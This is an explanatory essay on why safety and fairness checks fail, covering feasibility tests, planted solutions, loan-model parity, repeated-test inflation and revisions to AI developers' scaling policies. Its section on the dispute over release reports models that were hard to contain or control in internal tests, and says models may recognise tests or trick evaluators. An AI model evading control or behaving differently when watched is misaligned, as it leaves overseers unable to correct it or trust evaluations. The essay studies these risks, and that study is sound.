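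This flexibility reduces the test's power somewhat. Gangrade and colleagues use a bound from *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018). For measurements with a standard deviation of 1, it puts the average of 10,000 measurements within about 0.055 of the true mean at 95% confidence. A comparable bound for a fixed sample size gives 0.027, so the tester would need about four times as much data to match that precision. However, the test can end early if the margin is large.

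### A test for infinitely many options

Gangrade and colleagues designed their test for problems with too many options to measure one by one. Each option is a list of d numbers, such as the doses of d drugs, and its average score on each requirement is a weighted sum of those numbers. The tester doesn't know the weights and sees only noisy scores for the options tried. Because the same weights apply to every option, the scores from a few help estimate the rest.

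Each round of the test has four steps:

1. Use the results so far to find the range of weights that are still plausible.
2. Choose the option that would have the largest worst-case margin under the most favourable plausible weights, and note which requirement it would meet worst.
3. Try that option and add its score on that requirement to a running total.
4. Stop if the total is further from zero than noise and learning errors could explain. A positive total means "feasible" and a negative one "infeasible".

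This is a low-regret method, meaning that its total shortfall against always choosing the best option grows more slowly than the number of rounds. If a good option exists, the test increasingly chooses options with worst-case margins close to Γ, so the total rises by about Γ per round. If none exists, even the best option falls short by |Γ|, and the total eventually falls by at least about that much per round. After t rounds the total has moved by roughly tΓ, while noise and learning errors add up to only about d√t. The movement exceeds the errors once t is about d²/Γ², which is the average number of rounds the test needs, apart from logarithmic factors. Adding requirements increases this number only slightly.

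Gangrade and colleagues also proved that for some feasible problems, any reliable test needs a number of rounds at least proportional to d/Γ². Nobody has closed the gap between the d in this lower bound and the d² in the upper bound. The formulas describe how the number of rounds grows, but they are no use for choosing a sample size. With d at 20, Γ at 0.1 and δ at 5%, the lower bound shows only that the test needs at least about 18 rounds. The upper bound, whose constants the researchers did not try to reduce, is in the billions.

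Testing whether a solution exists usually takes less data than finding the best one. Suppose a company wants its crowdworkers to complete as many tasks as possible while keeping quality above a limit. There may be few excellent workers, so the best plan will probably include some who only just meet the limit. Confirming that a worker is 0.02 above it takes about a hundred times as much data as confirming that another is 0.2 above it. But to show that the limit is attainable, the company only needs evidence about its best workers. A developer can therefore use a small feasibility test to decide whether a long search is worth starting.

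In simulations with two requirements and between two and ten dimensions, the test gave the right answer in every run. The researchers could check the answers because they had built each problem to be feasible or infeasible. Stopping once the average of the options tried so far was provably good made the test about ten times faster on feasible problems. Step 2 was too hard to compute exactly, so they used an approximation that is practical only for a small number of requirements. The method also assumes that scores are weighted sums of known features, and a language model's rate of harmful answers doesn't depend on its weights in that way.

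Research on constrained bandits still often assumes that a solution exists. For example, *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (Stradi, Kalupahana and colleagues, 2026) assumes there is a strategy that satisfies every constraint by some margin in every round, and calls this assumption standard.

### Estimating the best result without finding it

A dataset too small to train the best model can sometimes be enough to estimate how well that model would perform. Kong and Valiant (2018), in *Estimating Learnability in the Sublinear Data Regime*, proved this for linear models, which predict an outcome from a weighted sum of d measurements. Learning the weights takes a number of examples roughly proportional to d. If the measurements are uncorrelated and on the same scale, estimating how much of the outcome's variation the best weights could explain takes only about √d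 examples.

The estimate works by comparing pairs of people. If the measurements carry information about the outcome, people with similar measurements will tend to have similar outcomes. Each pair provides very little evidence, but a few hundred people form tens of thousands of pairs. In Kong and Valiant's example, researchers have data on 20,000 genes from a few hundred patients. That is far too few patients to learn a good predictor of disease, but it may be enough to tell whether one exists.

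An estimate like this could show whether a specification is unattainable or the search failed. If a developer needs a model that explains 60% of the variation and the best linear model could explain only 30%, a better search among linear models won't help. But the reduction in the number of examples needed depends on the structure of the data. Kong and Valiant proved that without assumptions about how the measurements vary together or how large the weights are, even distinguishing a perfectly predictable outcome from pure noise requires about d examples.

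Other researchers have tried to extend the idea to decision policies. *Sublinear Optimal Policy Value Estimation in Contextual Bandits* (2019) estimates the value of the best policy with less data than finding that policy would take. *Estimating Optimal Policy Value in General Linear Contextual Bandits* (Lee, Kong and colleagues, 2023) proves that the general problem is hard, but also gives a practical way to estimate an upper bound on that value from about √d samples. Like the upper bound on the fairness frontier, this bound could show that no policy can reach a required level of performance.

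### Growing the data

For a large neural network, none of these tests can cover every candidate, so developers have to rely on rougher diagnostics that compare how often the whole process of training and checking succeeds under different conditions.

When Syed and Yasaei couldn't certify a rule for silencing alarms, they called the failure "model-limited" if the observed risk was already over the limit, and "sample-limited" if the observed risk was within the limit but its upper bound was not. They then estimated how many labelled alarms they would need to pass. Almost every failure looked sample-limited. These categories are only suggestive, because an observed risk can be on the wrong side of the limit by chance. A model-limited failure also doesn't show that the specification is infeasible, which would require a lower bound on risk above the limit for every available rule.

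A developer can also repeat the process with increasing amounts of data. Suppose the limit on harmful answers and δ are both 5%. The table gives the approximate pass rate in four situations, all with the exact binomial bound and the same training process.

| Model that the search finds | 1,000 test prompts | 2,700 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% harm rate every time | 41% | 80% | over 99% | over 99% |
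| 4.9% every time | 6% | 8% | 11% | 42% |
| 4% in three runs out of ten, otherwise 6% | 13% | 24% | 30% | 30% |
| 6% every time | under 1% | under 1% | under 1% | under 1% |

A pass rate that climbs steadily, as in the first row, suggests that the earlier failures came from a lack of evidence. A plateau is harder to interpret. The second row looks almost flat between 1,000 and 10,000 prompts because the margin is very small, even though the specification is feasible.

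If no available model met the limit, at most 5% of runs would pass, so a pass rate that plateaus at 30% shows that the specification is feasible and that the search often misses models that meet the limit. Even a few runs can provide this evidence, since with an infeasible specification the chance of four or more passes in 20 independent runs is under 2%. Each run needs fresh test data, because runs that reuse the same prompts can all pass due to the same lucky sample.

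A plateau near zero doesn't show that the specification is infeasible. The fourth row would look the same whether no model could get below 6% or a 4% model existed and the search missed it. More test data can't distinguish these explanations. A different training method, more computing power or several random starting points might help distinguish them, although repeated failure would make infeasibility more likely without proving it.

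### Loosening the thresholds

Another diagnostic is to check which limits the candidate model could pass. For a single model, this gives no information beyond the confidence interval, because the model passes any limit at or above the interval's upper bound.

The developer can learn more by retraining the model for each harm limit and checking how well it meets the other requirements. Suppose needless refusals must stay below 10%, and the best models found have needless refusal rates of 4%, 6% and 9% as the harm limit tightens from 8% to 7% to 6%. The two requirements will probably conflict before the harm limit reaches 5%, at least for this training method. This prediction is extrapolated from the models the search found, and a better search might find models with lower refusal rates at every limit.

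These sweeps can sometimes expose a search failure. Any model that meets a strict limit also meets a looser one, so a perfect search would never do worse at the looser limit. If a developer finds an acceptable model at 5% but not at 6%, with the same test data, the search missed a valid model at 6%.

Kim, Andradóttir and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility Determination for Subjective Probability Constraints*, developed a formal version of this test for a finite list of simulated systems. In their example, a company wants the chances of running out of stock and of exceeding its budget to be at most 1% each. If no stocking policy qualifies, it considers looser limits such as 5% or 10%. Their procedure uses the same observations for every limit and controls the overall probability of a wrong answer.

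To ensure the test ends, the procedure accepts either answer for systems very close to a limit. The user sets how close by choosing a ratio of odds. With a ratio of 1.5 and a limit of 5%, the guarantee applies only to systems below about 3.4% or above about 7.3%. The guarantee also requires the user to list all the limits in advance. Kim and colleagues let users add limits after seeing the first results, but they describe that version as a heuristic and don't prove that it controls the error rate.

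### Planting a solution

The most direct way to test for a search failure is to give the process a problem with a known solution. A developer might build a version of the task that an existing model is known to solve, make sure the search could in principle reach that model or an equivalent one, and run the whole process without revealing the answer. Submitting the known solution straight to the safety check measures the check's power, while running the full process measures the search as well. If the known solution passes 48 times out of 50 when submitted directly, but the full process succeeds only 12 times, the search is the main problem.

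These runs also estimate how often the process succeeds when a solution exists, which a result of "no solution found" does not. If the process succeeds in all 20 planted runs, its true success rate is at least 86% at 95% confidence. If the real task is as hard as the planted one, a failure on it then raises the probability of infeasibility from 50% to about 87%. With 59 successes out of 59, a failure raises that probability to about 95%.

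The planted solution has to resemble the one the developer is looking for. If it meets the limit by 3 points, success is only weak evidence that the process could find and certify a model with a margin of half a point. The planted solution may also be easier to reach, especially if the developer made it by slightly altering the model from which the search starts. The developer can vary both the margin and the distance from the starting point to find where the process begins to fail. Failure on the real task is then evidence that no solution easier than that exists, though harder ones may still exist.

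## When AI developers cannot rule out a danger

Some harms are too rare or too serious for developers to measure directly. Benchmarks of ordinary size provide little evidence about rare harms, and a company cannot let people try to build a biological weapon to see whether its model would help them. Developers therefore rely on indirect evidence, such as exams and supervised trials, and several have published policies on how to respond when that evidence suggests danger.

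Anthropic published the first of these, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, count eleven other companies with similar policies in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026). Under the original RSP, a model that reached a certain capability level had to have matching safeguards, and Anthropic committed to pause if it couldn't put them in place.

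A developer can comply with a policy like this either by showing that a model is below the threshold or by adding the safeguards. If tests are inconclusive, adding the safeguards is enough. If the developer cannot add them either, it can comply only by pausing.

### Safeguards as a precaution

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a stricter set of safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), without having established that the model needed them. The model would need them if it could significantly help people with a basic technical education make or obtain chemical or biological weapons. The safeguards include software that screens requests and answers for content about these weapons, and tighter security against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves.

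The tests in Anthropic's *System card: Claude Opus 4 & Claude Sonnet 4* (2025) included virology problems, attempts by experts to get dangerous help from the model, trials of how much it would help someone acquire a biological weapon, and a test of whether it could evade the screening of DNA orders. Anthropic reported that Opus 4 did clearly better on the key tests than Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had not needed ASL-3. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explained the decision in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, saying the company did not know that the model was risky, but "it's close enough that we can't rule it out".

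Anthropic was in effect taking "the model is dangerous" as its null hypothesis, like the pessimist's test for fairness, so inconclusive results led to more protection. If the model was harmless, the extra safeguards would cost the company some money and wrongly block some users' requests, but Anthropic could relax them once further tests ruled out the danger. If the model was dangerous, too little protection might have helped someone cause mass deaths.

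Further testing has not settled the matter. Anthropic (2026) reports that by February 2026 its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly. Those tests no longer supported a strong argument that the risk was low, but they did not show that it was high either. The company also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous. Such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

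Adding examples fixes an ordinary underpowered check, but adding exam questions would not have helped here. If harmless and dangerous models can both answer nearly every question correctly, a longer exam only measures the same uninformative score more precisely. A laboratory trial tests something closer to the real danger, but its result applies to a model that newer ones have already surpassed.

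OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's equivalent of the RSP, a model has "High" capability in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could do this, but treated the system as having High capability and applied the corresponding safeguards.

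Both companies could be cautious because the safeguards already existed. Anthropic says it could implement ASL-3 at reasonable cost, and its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) argued that its measures met the standard. That argument needs checking over time because safeguards can lapse. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the personal blog ai.rud.is, Anthropic later disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers (screening software) that it had not noticed earlier.

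### Requirements out of reach

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy as *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic hopes to promote the recommendations, but it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

| What the AI system could do | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the whole industry |
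|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons | Keep ASL-3 protections or better | A strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Help expert-backed teams make new weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19 | Extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses, and advise policymakers | A similar argument covering well-resourced attackers, probably with security around RAND's level 4 |
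| Automate or dramatically speed up AI research | Research stronger security, monitor AI development inside the company, and publish risk reports with external review | A strong argument covering states, malicious insiders and the AI systems themselves, probably with security around RAND's level 4 |

Some of Anthropic's reasons concern evidence. It had hoped that once a model crossed a threshold, other companies and governments would see the danger and act. But it found the thresholds "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Anthropic could respond to its own doubts by adding safeguards, but those doubts were a weak argument for asking everyone else to do the same, especially after the political climate had turned towards competitiveness and growth. This ambiguity helps explain why collective action did not follow, but it is not a reason to think that Anthropic couldn't build stronger safeguards.

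Anthropic points to the difficulty of the safeguards. Its main example comes from a report by RAND, a research organisation, which defines five levels of security for model weights. Level 5 is meant to stop top-priority operations by the world's most capable hacking institutions. RAND calls it "currently not possible" and expects reaching it to require help from national security agencies. This is good evidence that no company could reach level 5 alone. But the new recommendations refer to level 4, so RAND's statement doesn't show that the security Anthropic moved out of its own commitments is unattainable.

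Anthropic also argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic could still keep the old commitment under this argument, because a company that pauses satisfies any rule against deploying dangerous models, just as a system that declines every question satisfies a limit on wrong answers. The conflict arises only if Anthropic must also stay among the leading developers. If Anthropic is right about the costs of strong safeguards, it cannot keep risk low, stay at the frontier and act alone all at once, though it may be able to do any two. It could pause, accept more risk, or persuade others to adopt the same safeguards.

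A safety requirement that one company cannot meet while competing may still be attainable if companies coordinate. Coordination would remove the competitive disadvantage of slowing down and could make the security requirement easier to meet. Under the recommendations for automated AI research, developers must defend against the strongest likely attackers outside an industry-wide safety regime. Members of the regime need not treat one another as threats, so each developer has fewer attackers to keep out as more actors join.

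Anthropic could have kept its old structure by defining the higher safety levels so that they were easy to meet, but it rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. Readers can at least see the gap between what the company thinks would be adequate and what it promises to do.

### When evidence about competitors is unclear

Under Version 3.0, Anthropic still commits to delaying development and deployment in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models. Anthropic at first defined these as models that could bring about two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, in one year.

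- Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It will then delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument. Anthropic will then delay until it has reduced risk at least as much as they have.

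Anthropic warns that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. When the evidence is unclear, neither commitment clearly requires a delay, so the new policy leaves Anthropic free to continue when it is in doubt about competitors. This reverses the default from May 2025, when doubt about Claude Opus 4 was enough to trigger the stricter safeguards.

Anthropic also remains free to stop. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in other situations too. But a promise to consider pausing is hard for outsiders to check.

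### Criticism of the rewrite

Williams and Freund were most concerned about the loss of the pause commitment, which they argue makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking the old commitment would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators, while keeping it would have credibly signaled that the company thought the danger was serious. They think a report that admits to high risk while defending deployment would not have the same effect.

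The old commitment was less firm than many people believed. From its second version, the RSP contained a footnote allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund say Anthropic failed to correct the impression that the commitment was binding, and that some people have lost trust in its promises as a result. They also worry that other companies will weaken their own policies and cite Anthropic as an excuse.

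They think the collective action problem is real, but argue that if one company can't solve it alone, Anthropic's own logic implies that it should press harder for regulation. They also think it could have made more promises that don't depend on anyone else, such as minimum spending on its safety goals or board approval before it deploys models above a certain capability.

Anthropic defends the rewrite partly by arguing that the old policy gave it a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could bring heavy costs or even a pause. Williams and Freund add that using the escape clause would have tempted Anthropic to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. On balance, they prefer an honest account of the constraints to a promise the company would not keep, and they came to view the rewrite more positively as they studied it.

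Williams and Freund also value that Anthropic must now publish a roadmap of safety goals and, every three to six months, a risk report covering released models and some internal ones. The goals are not binding, but some have produced results. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met one in October 2026, almost three months early, by building an automated system for finding ways past its biological-weapons classifiers. Williams and Freund are concerned that Anthropic sets the goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

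Like Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have made commitments that depend on their competitors. In its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025, Google DeepMind described some mitigations as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other developers adopted them too. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and make sure it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. These clauses, too, concern whether safety measures are worthwhile given the competition, not whether they are technically possible.

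### Thresholds that moved

Another criticism is that a threshold means little if a company can change it as its models approach it. The timing of Anthropic's changes gives this criticism some support. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automating the work of an entry-level AI researcher, but that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. If the model had crossed it, Anthropic would have had to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risks of models pursuing goals of their own. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed that threshold and kept only a higher one, for a doubling in the pace of AI progress.

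Because Anthropic doubted its own assessments, it had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every new model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. It took the same precaution with ASL-3.

It then revised the remaining threshold twice. Version 3.1, in April, clarified that the doubling referred to progress in AI capabilities, not to researchers' productivity. If progress in a normal year multiplied effective computing power by 9, a year at double the pace would multiply it by 81, but doubling researchers' productivity might increase it by much less.

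Version 3.4, in July, covered the case where AI tools speed up research while something else slows it down. If the tools doubled the pace and other factors halved it, overall progress would look the same as before, and the threshold would not be met. Anthropic reasons that such a trend could continue without accelerating, and that the threshold is meant for detecting runaway self-improvement. It admits that this has "proven difficult to operationalize". Version 3.3 also changed the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons from whether a model could significantly help a threat actor to whether it could replace scarce, world-leading experts.

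Even after these changes, Anthropic eventually concluded that it had met the research threshold. In its August 2026 risk report, according to a summary on the investment platform Webull, it judged that its models did not meet the threshold, but with less confidence than before because they had begun to "saturate" its most concrete tests. Zinner (2026) notes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company then declared in a securities filing of 10 November that it had met the threshold. It based this on its rate of progress and its expectations for future models. A day earlier, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, it had judged that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

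The two statements are compatible because version 3.4 allows Anthropic to count expected as well as observed acceleration. A company trying to avoid the threshold could easily have waited. But the declaration also has lighter consequences than it once would have. It brings outside review of heavily redacted risk reports and work towards published goals, but does not by itself require a pause. This fits both Anthropic's argument that lighter consequences lead to franker declarations and the critics' complaint that crossing a threshold no longer forces the company to stop.

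The best outside evidence comes from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities. METR reviewed Anthropic's first risk report, from February 2026, and concluded that the company had not adequately supported its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. This did not imply that the risk was high. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

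Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR also estimated the pace of progress. It found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. The threshold is also a doubling, although Anthropic measures it against a somewhat different baseline. The interval is too wide to show which side of the threshold the company is on.

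Other researchers can't easily narrow the uncertainty. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to protect information that could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions, but it said much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

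### The dispute over release

By November 2026 the disagreement had reached the companies' own staff. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that many employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. More than two dozen sources said the models had been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, but others were not convinced and wanted the companies to stop training new models.

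Those who call the problem fixable think the search has missed a solution, or at most that current methods can't meet the requirement but better ones could. They believe a safe version of these models is within reach and the companies should keep looking for it. Those who want training to stop believe that the requirement is unattainable for now, and that each more capable model makes it harder to meet. Neither group has a working solution or anything like a certificate of infeasibility. Researchers have not found a way to control the models, which is equivalent to a result of "no solution found". How much that proves depends on how likely the search was to find a solution if one existed.

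One researcher raised a different problem, that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". A dangerous model could then pass the check. A larger test would not help, since all the earlier guarantees assume that a model behaves in the test as it will in use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) calls severe hidden misalignment across a model's behaviour very unlikely, but lists among the limitations that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

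The Axios report is good evidence that the disagreement exists, but anonymous accounts without published test results can't show who is right. Some staff want to keep the strongest models for internal use, which would remove the requirement that they be safe for the public. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Employees who use such a model to write code or run research still give it access to valuable systems. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

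Six days later Anthropic announced a pause that its policy had not clearly required. In *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Johnson (2026) reports that the company postponed the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models need. It also limited internal use of one model while it strengthened monitoring and controls. Anthropic will review its progress in January and may extend the delay.

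A delay of a few weeks makes sense only if the company thinks the problem is fixable. Better misuse classifiers would also address only part of the employees' concern, because they stop people from misusing a model but do little about a model that its developers can't control. The internal limits deal more directly with that second risk.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes that he believes it is possible to build AI safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". That is a much higher bar than the one for delaying a release, which weak classifiers were enough to meet. Anthropic would stop altogether only if it concluded that safe AI was impossible, and no number of failed attempts can prove that.

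## What to do for each cause of failure

A developer should find out why a check failed before changing anything. The cheapest steps come first because they can make the expensive ones unnecessary:

1. Check whether the requirements contradict one another.
2. Work out whether any result could have passed.
3. Estimate the best that a model using the available data could do.
4. Compute bounds on whether any candidate meets the specification.
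5. If the answer is still unclear, record "undecided", along with how much evidence would settle it.

### A loan model, step by step

Suppose a bank wants a model to decide who gets a small loan. Lenders normally learn whether applicants repay only if they approve them, a problem that Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) discuss in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*. This bank avoided the problem by running a trial in which it lent to all applicants, 3,600 from a larger group and 400 from a smaller one. The repayment rate was 80% in the larger group and 55% in the smaller one.

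The specification has three parity requirements, each of which limits a gap between the groups to 5 percentage points. It also has a performance requirement. In each group, the model must approve at least 80% of the people who would repay and no more than 30% of those who would default. The bank's candidate produces these results on the trial data:

| Approval rate among | Larger group | Smaller group | Gap | Upper bound on the gap |
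|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 74% | 56% | 18 | 22.5 |
| Those who would repay | 87% | 85% | 2 | 6.1 |
| Those who would default | 22% | 20% | 2 | 7.5 |

The bounds use the bell-curve approximation at 95% confidence. The candidate meets the performance requirement but fails all three parity requirements.

Checking for a contradiction takes only algebra. A group's overall approval rate is the average of its approval rates for repayers and defaulters, weighted by how many of each it has. To bring the overall rates as close together as the other requirements allow, a model would approve 80% of repayers and 25% of defaulters in the larger group, and 85% and 30% in the smaller one. The overall rates would then be 69% and 60.25%, a gap of 8.75 points. No model can make the gap smaller and still meet the other requirements, so the specification is contradictory. Sampling error doesn't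 change this conclusion, because the repayment rates differ by 25 points, give or take 5, and even a difference of 20 would put the approval rates at least 6 points apart.

Suppose the bank's board consults its regulator and consumer groups, then raises the limit on the overall gap to match the 25-point difference in repayment rates. The candidate now passes that requirement but still fails the other two.

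Next, the bank asks whether any result could have passed. The trial included only 180 defaulters from the smaller group. For a model that approves about 20% of defaulters, the allowance for sampling error is 5.5 points, so the model would fail even if the observed gap were zero. For repayers the allowance is 4.1 points, so a model passes that requirement only if the observed gap is below 0.9 points. With Hoeffding's inequality, the allowances would be 8.6 points for repayers and 10.2 for defaulters, and every model would fail both requirements.

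The third step is to estimate how accurate a model can be within the parity limits. Suppose the method that Wang and colleagues used for the COMPAS data shows that no model using the bank's records could be more than 87% accurate within those limits. A model that only just met the performance requirement would be about 78% accurate, so the 87% maximum doesn't rule out the specification. The candidate is 85% accurate, so better training on the same records could add at most 2 percentage points.

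Finally, the bank applies the three-way rule for feasibility and records "undecided". It can't record "feasible" because the candidate's upper bounds are over the limits, or "infeasible" because the candidate's true gaps could easily be below 5 points. If the true gap among defaulters is 2 points, the bank would need about 3,100 applicants from the smaller group and 28,000 from the larger one to have an 80% chance of passing that requirement. If the true gap is zero, it would need about half as many.

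### Settling a contradiction

The bank's original conflict involves all four requirements, since dropping any one of them leaves a set that some model could meet. Elastic relaxation gives the smallest change that would work, but there are several ways to make it:

- Raise the limit on the overall approval gap from 5 points to 8.75.
- Raise all three parity limits to about 7.1 points.
- Require the model to approve only 65% of repayers instead of 80%.

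Each change makes the requirements mathematically possible to meet, but they affect different people. The last one keeps every parity limit by letting the bank refuse more people in both groups who would have repaid. Philosophers call this levelling down, and it happens in practice. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (Tomar, 2025) tested a common method that equalises error rates by giving each group its own decision threshold. Accuracy fell by 13.3 points both across the whole population and in the worst-off group, but an audit that published only the gaps between groups would have recorded an improvement.

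The limits also need to be loosened by more than the minimum that makes the specification possible. With only the minimum, a model that met the new limits would be exactly at several of them, and a model exactly at a limit passes a 95% check only 5% of the time.

An engineer can name the conflicting requirements and calculate these options, but shouldn't choose among them alone. Whoever has authority over the requirements should make the choice and publish the old limit, the new one and the reason for the change. There is a serious objection to the board's 25-point limit. If the groups repay at different rates partly because of past discrimination, the board accepts the result of that discrimination by adopting the new limit. People can only raise that objection if they know the limit has changed.

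### When the specification is out of reach

If the requirements are consistent but no available model meets them, the remedy depends on what holds the models back. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, divide the gap between groups in a model's error rates into three parts:

- **Variance** is error that changes with the particular training sample. More training examples from the worse-served group may reduce it.
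- **Bias** is error that remains because the type of model is too rigid to fit both groups. A different type of model may reduce it.
- **Noise** is error that remains even for the best possible model, because the recorded facts don't determine the outcome. Only new facts about each person can reduce it.

In the loan case, noise might be higher in the smaller group because fewer of its members have long credit histories. Rent payments might then predict repayment better than anything the bank now records. Chen and colleagues warn against forcing parity on a model when the data are the problem, because the model can then close the gap only by becoming less accurate for some people.

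Another suggestion is to plot error against the number of training examples. The curve usually falls quickly and then flattens towards a floor. If the requirement is below that floor, more training data won't help. However, the floor is hard to estimate from samples of ordinary size, so the curve is better evidence that more data will help than that it won't.

If the bank can't improve the model, it can narrow the model's use, for example to applicants with at least two years of records. It can also have the model refer uncertain cases to a loan officer. Both options can move the disparity elsewhere. If the model refers 10% of the larger group and 40% of the smaller one, the gap among the remaining decisions may be acceptably small while a larger share of the smaller group waits weeks for an answer. The parity requirements should cover referrals too. If none of this works, the bank should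 not deploy the model.

### When the search missed a good model

If a planted solution or a plateau in the pass rate points to a search failure, the remedy is to use several random starting points, a different optimiser or a broader class of models. If candidates often look good during selection but then fail the check, a wider allowance during selection may help.

Laufer and colleagues proved that finding a model with less disparity at the same level of performance is NP-hard in general, but they argue that this difficulty is unlikely to stop developers in practice. They generated many random variations of the same type of model, which in some cases reduced disparity on new data, sometimes without reducing performance.

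In lending, giving up early can also be a legal risk. Under the US doctrine of disparate impact, a lender can defend a disparity as necessary for its business, but a rejected applicant can rebut that defense by producing an equally effective model with a smaller disparity. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that such a model exists in nearly all cases and that companies have a duty to make reasonable efforts to find it. "Nearly all" is a strong claim, and even if it's true, the model with the smaller disparity may still exceed a fixed limit such as 5 points.

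### When there is too little evidence

The bank's allowance comes mostly from the smaller group. One more defaulter from that group would reduce the variance of the estimated gap about 15 times as much as one more from the larger group, so the bank should recruit from the smaller group first rather than enlarge the whole sample.

Even so, the full trial would be expensive. With 31,000 applicants, about 7,000 loans would default, compared with 900 in the first trial. The bank could instead run the model on people who defaulted in past years, which costs almost nothing. But those people all got loans under the old rules, so they may differ from the people the old rules turned away who would have defaulted. If they do, the estimate could be wrong even if a larger sample makes its interval narrow.

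A tighter bound may also help if it is valid for the data and the bank chooses it before seeing the results. A more precise test may help too. The bank could submit 400 pairs of applications that are identical except for details that reveal the applicant's group. If the model makes the same decision for both applications in a pair 98% of the time, the allowance is only about 1.2 points. The test is precise because each pair controls for everything else. However, it only measures whether revealing the group changes the decision, so a model can pass it and still approve the groups' repayers at very different rates.

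For some requirements, no practical sample is large enough, so the developer has to rely on evidence about how the system works and how it was built. The best such evidence is a design that makes the failure impossible or easy to bound. For example, *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (Sun, Zeng and Wang, 2026) studies AI agents that analyse data and make decisions such as whether a generic drug matches the original. If an agent can only choose among a fixed set of analyses, each ending in ordinary code, its rate of false approvals can't exceed that of a rule that approves whenever any of the analyses would. A developer can measure that rule's rate with little compute, without running the language model, and the limit still holds if the developer replaces the model.

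Evidence about process is weaker. Laufer and colleagues point out that a court comparing two lending models has no fresh test data, and that someone can nearly always construct a model that looks perfect on the existing data. They argue that the court must therefore judge whether a proposed model is reasonable, partly by whether it is much more complex than the original. A bank might similarly show which alternatives it tried and why it rejected them. This evidence doesn't produce a 95% bound, so the bank shouldn't report it as a passed check.

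### Retesting until something passes

A system exactly at the limit passes a 95% check up to 5% of the time. If the developer runs ten independent checks and accepts any pass, the probability of a false pass can reach 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. With 14 checks it can exceed half, and with enough checks even an impossible specification will appear to be met.

Repeating a test is most likely to let an unsafe system pass when its harm rate is just over the limit. The earlier check ran 299 trials and allowed no harmful answers, to rule out a harm rate of 1%. A system with a harm rate of 1.5% passes this check about 1.1% of the time, but has about a 10% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. At a harm rate of 2%, the chance of passing at least once in ten attempts is only about 2%.

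Chettupalli and Dingari (2026), in *Certifying That an Agent Skill Helps*, measured the effect of repeated testing in simulations of a registry for agent skills, which are packages of instructions that AI agents can load. The registry admits a skill only if tests show that it helps. A useless skill that its author submitted 20 times got in 42.4% of the time, although each test was valid. The registry also admitted between 20% and 34.5% of useless skills when it reran a t-test after every question and stopped at the first good result.

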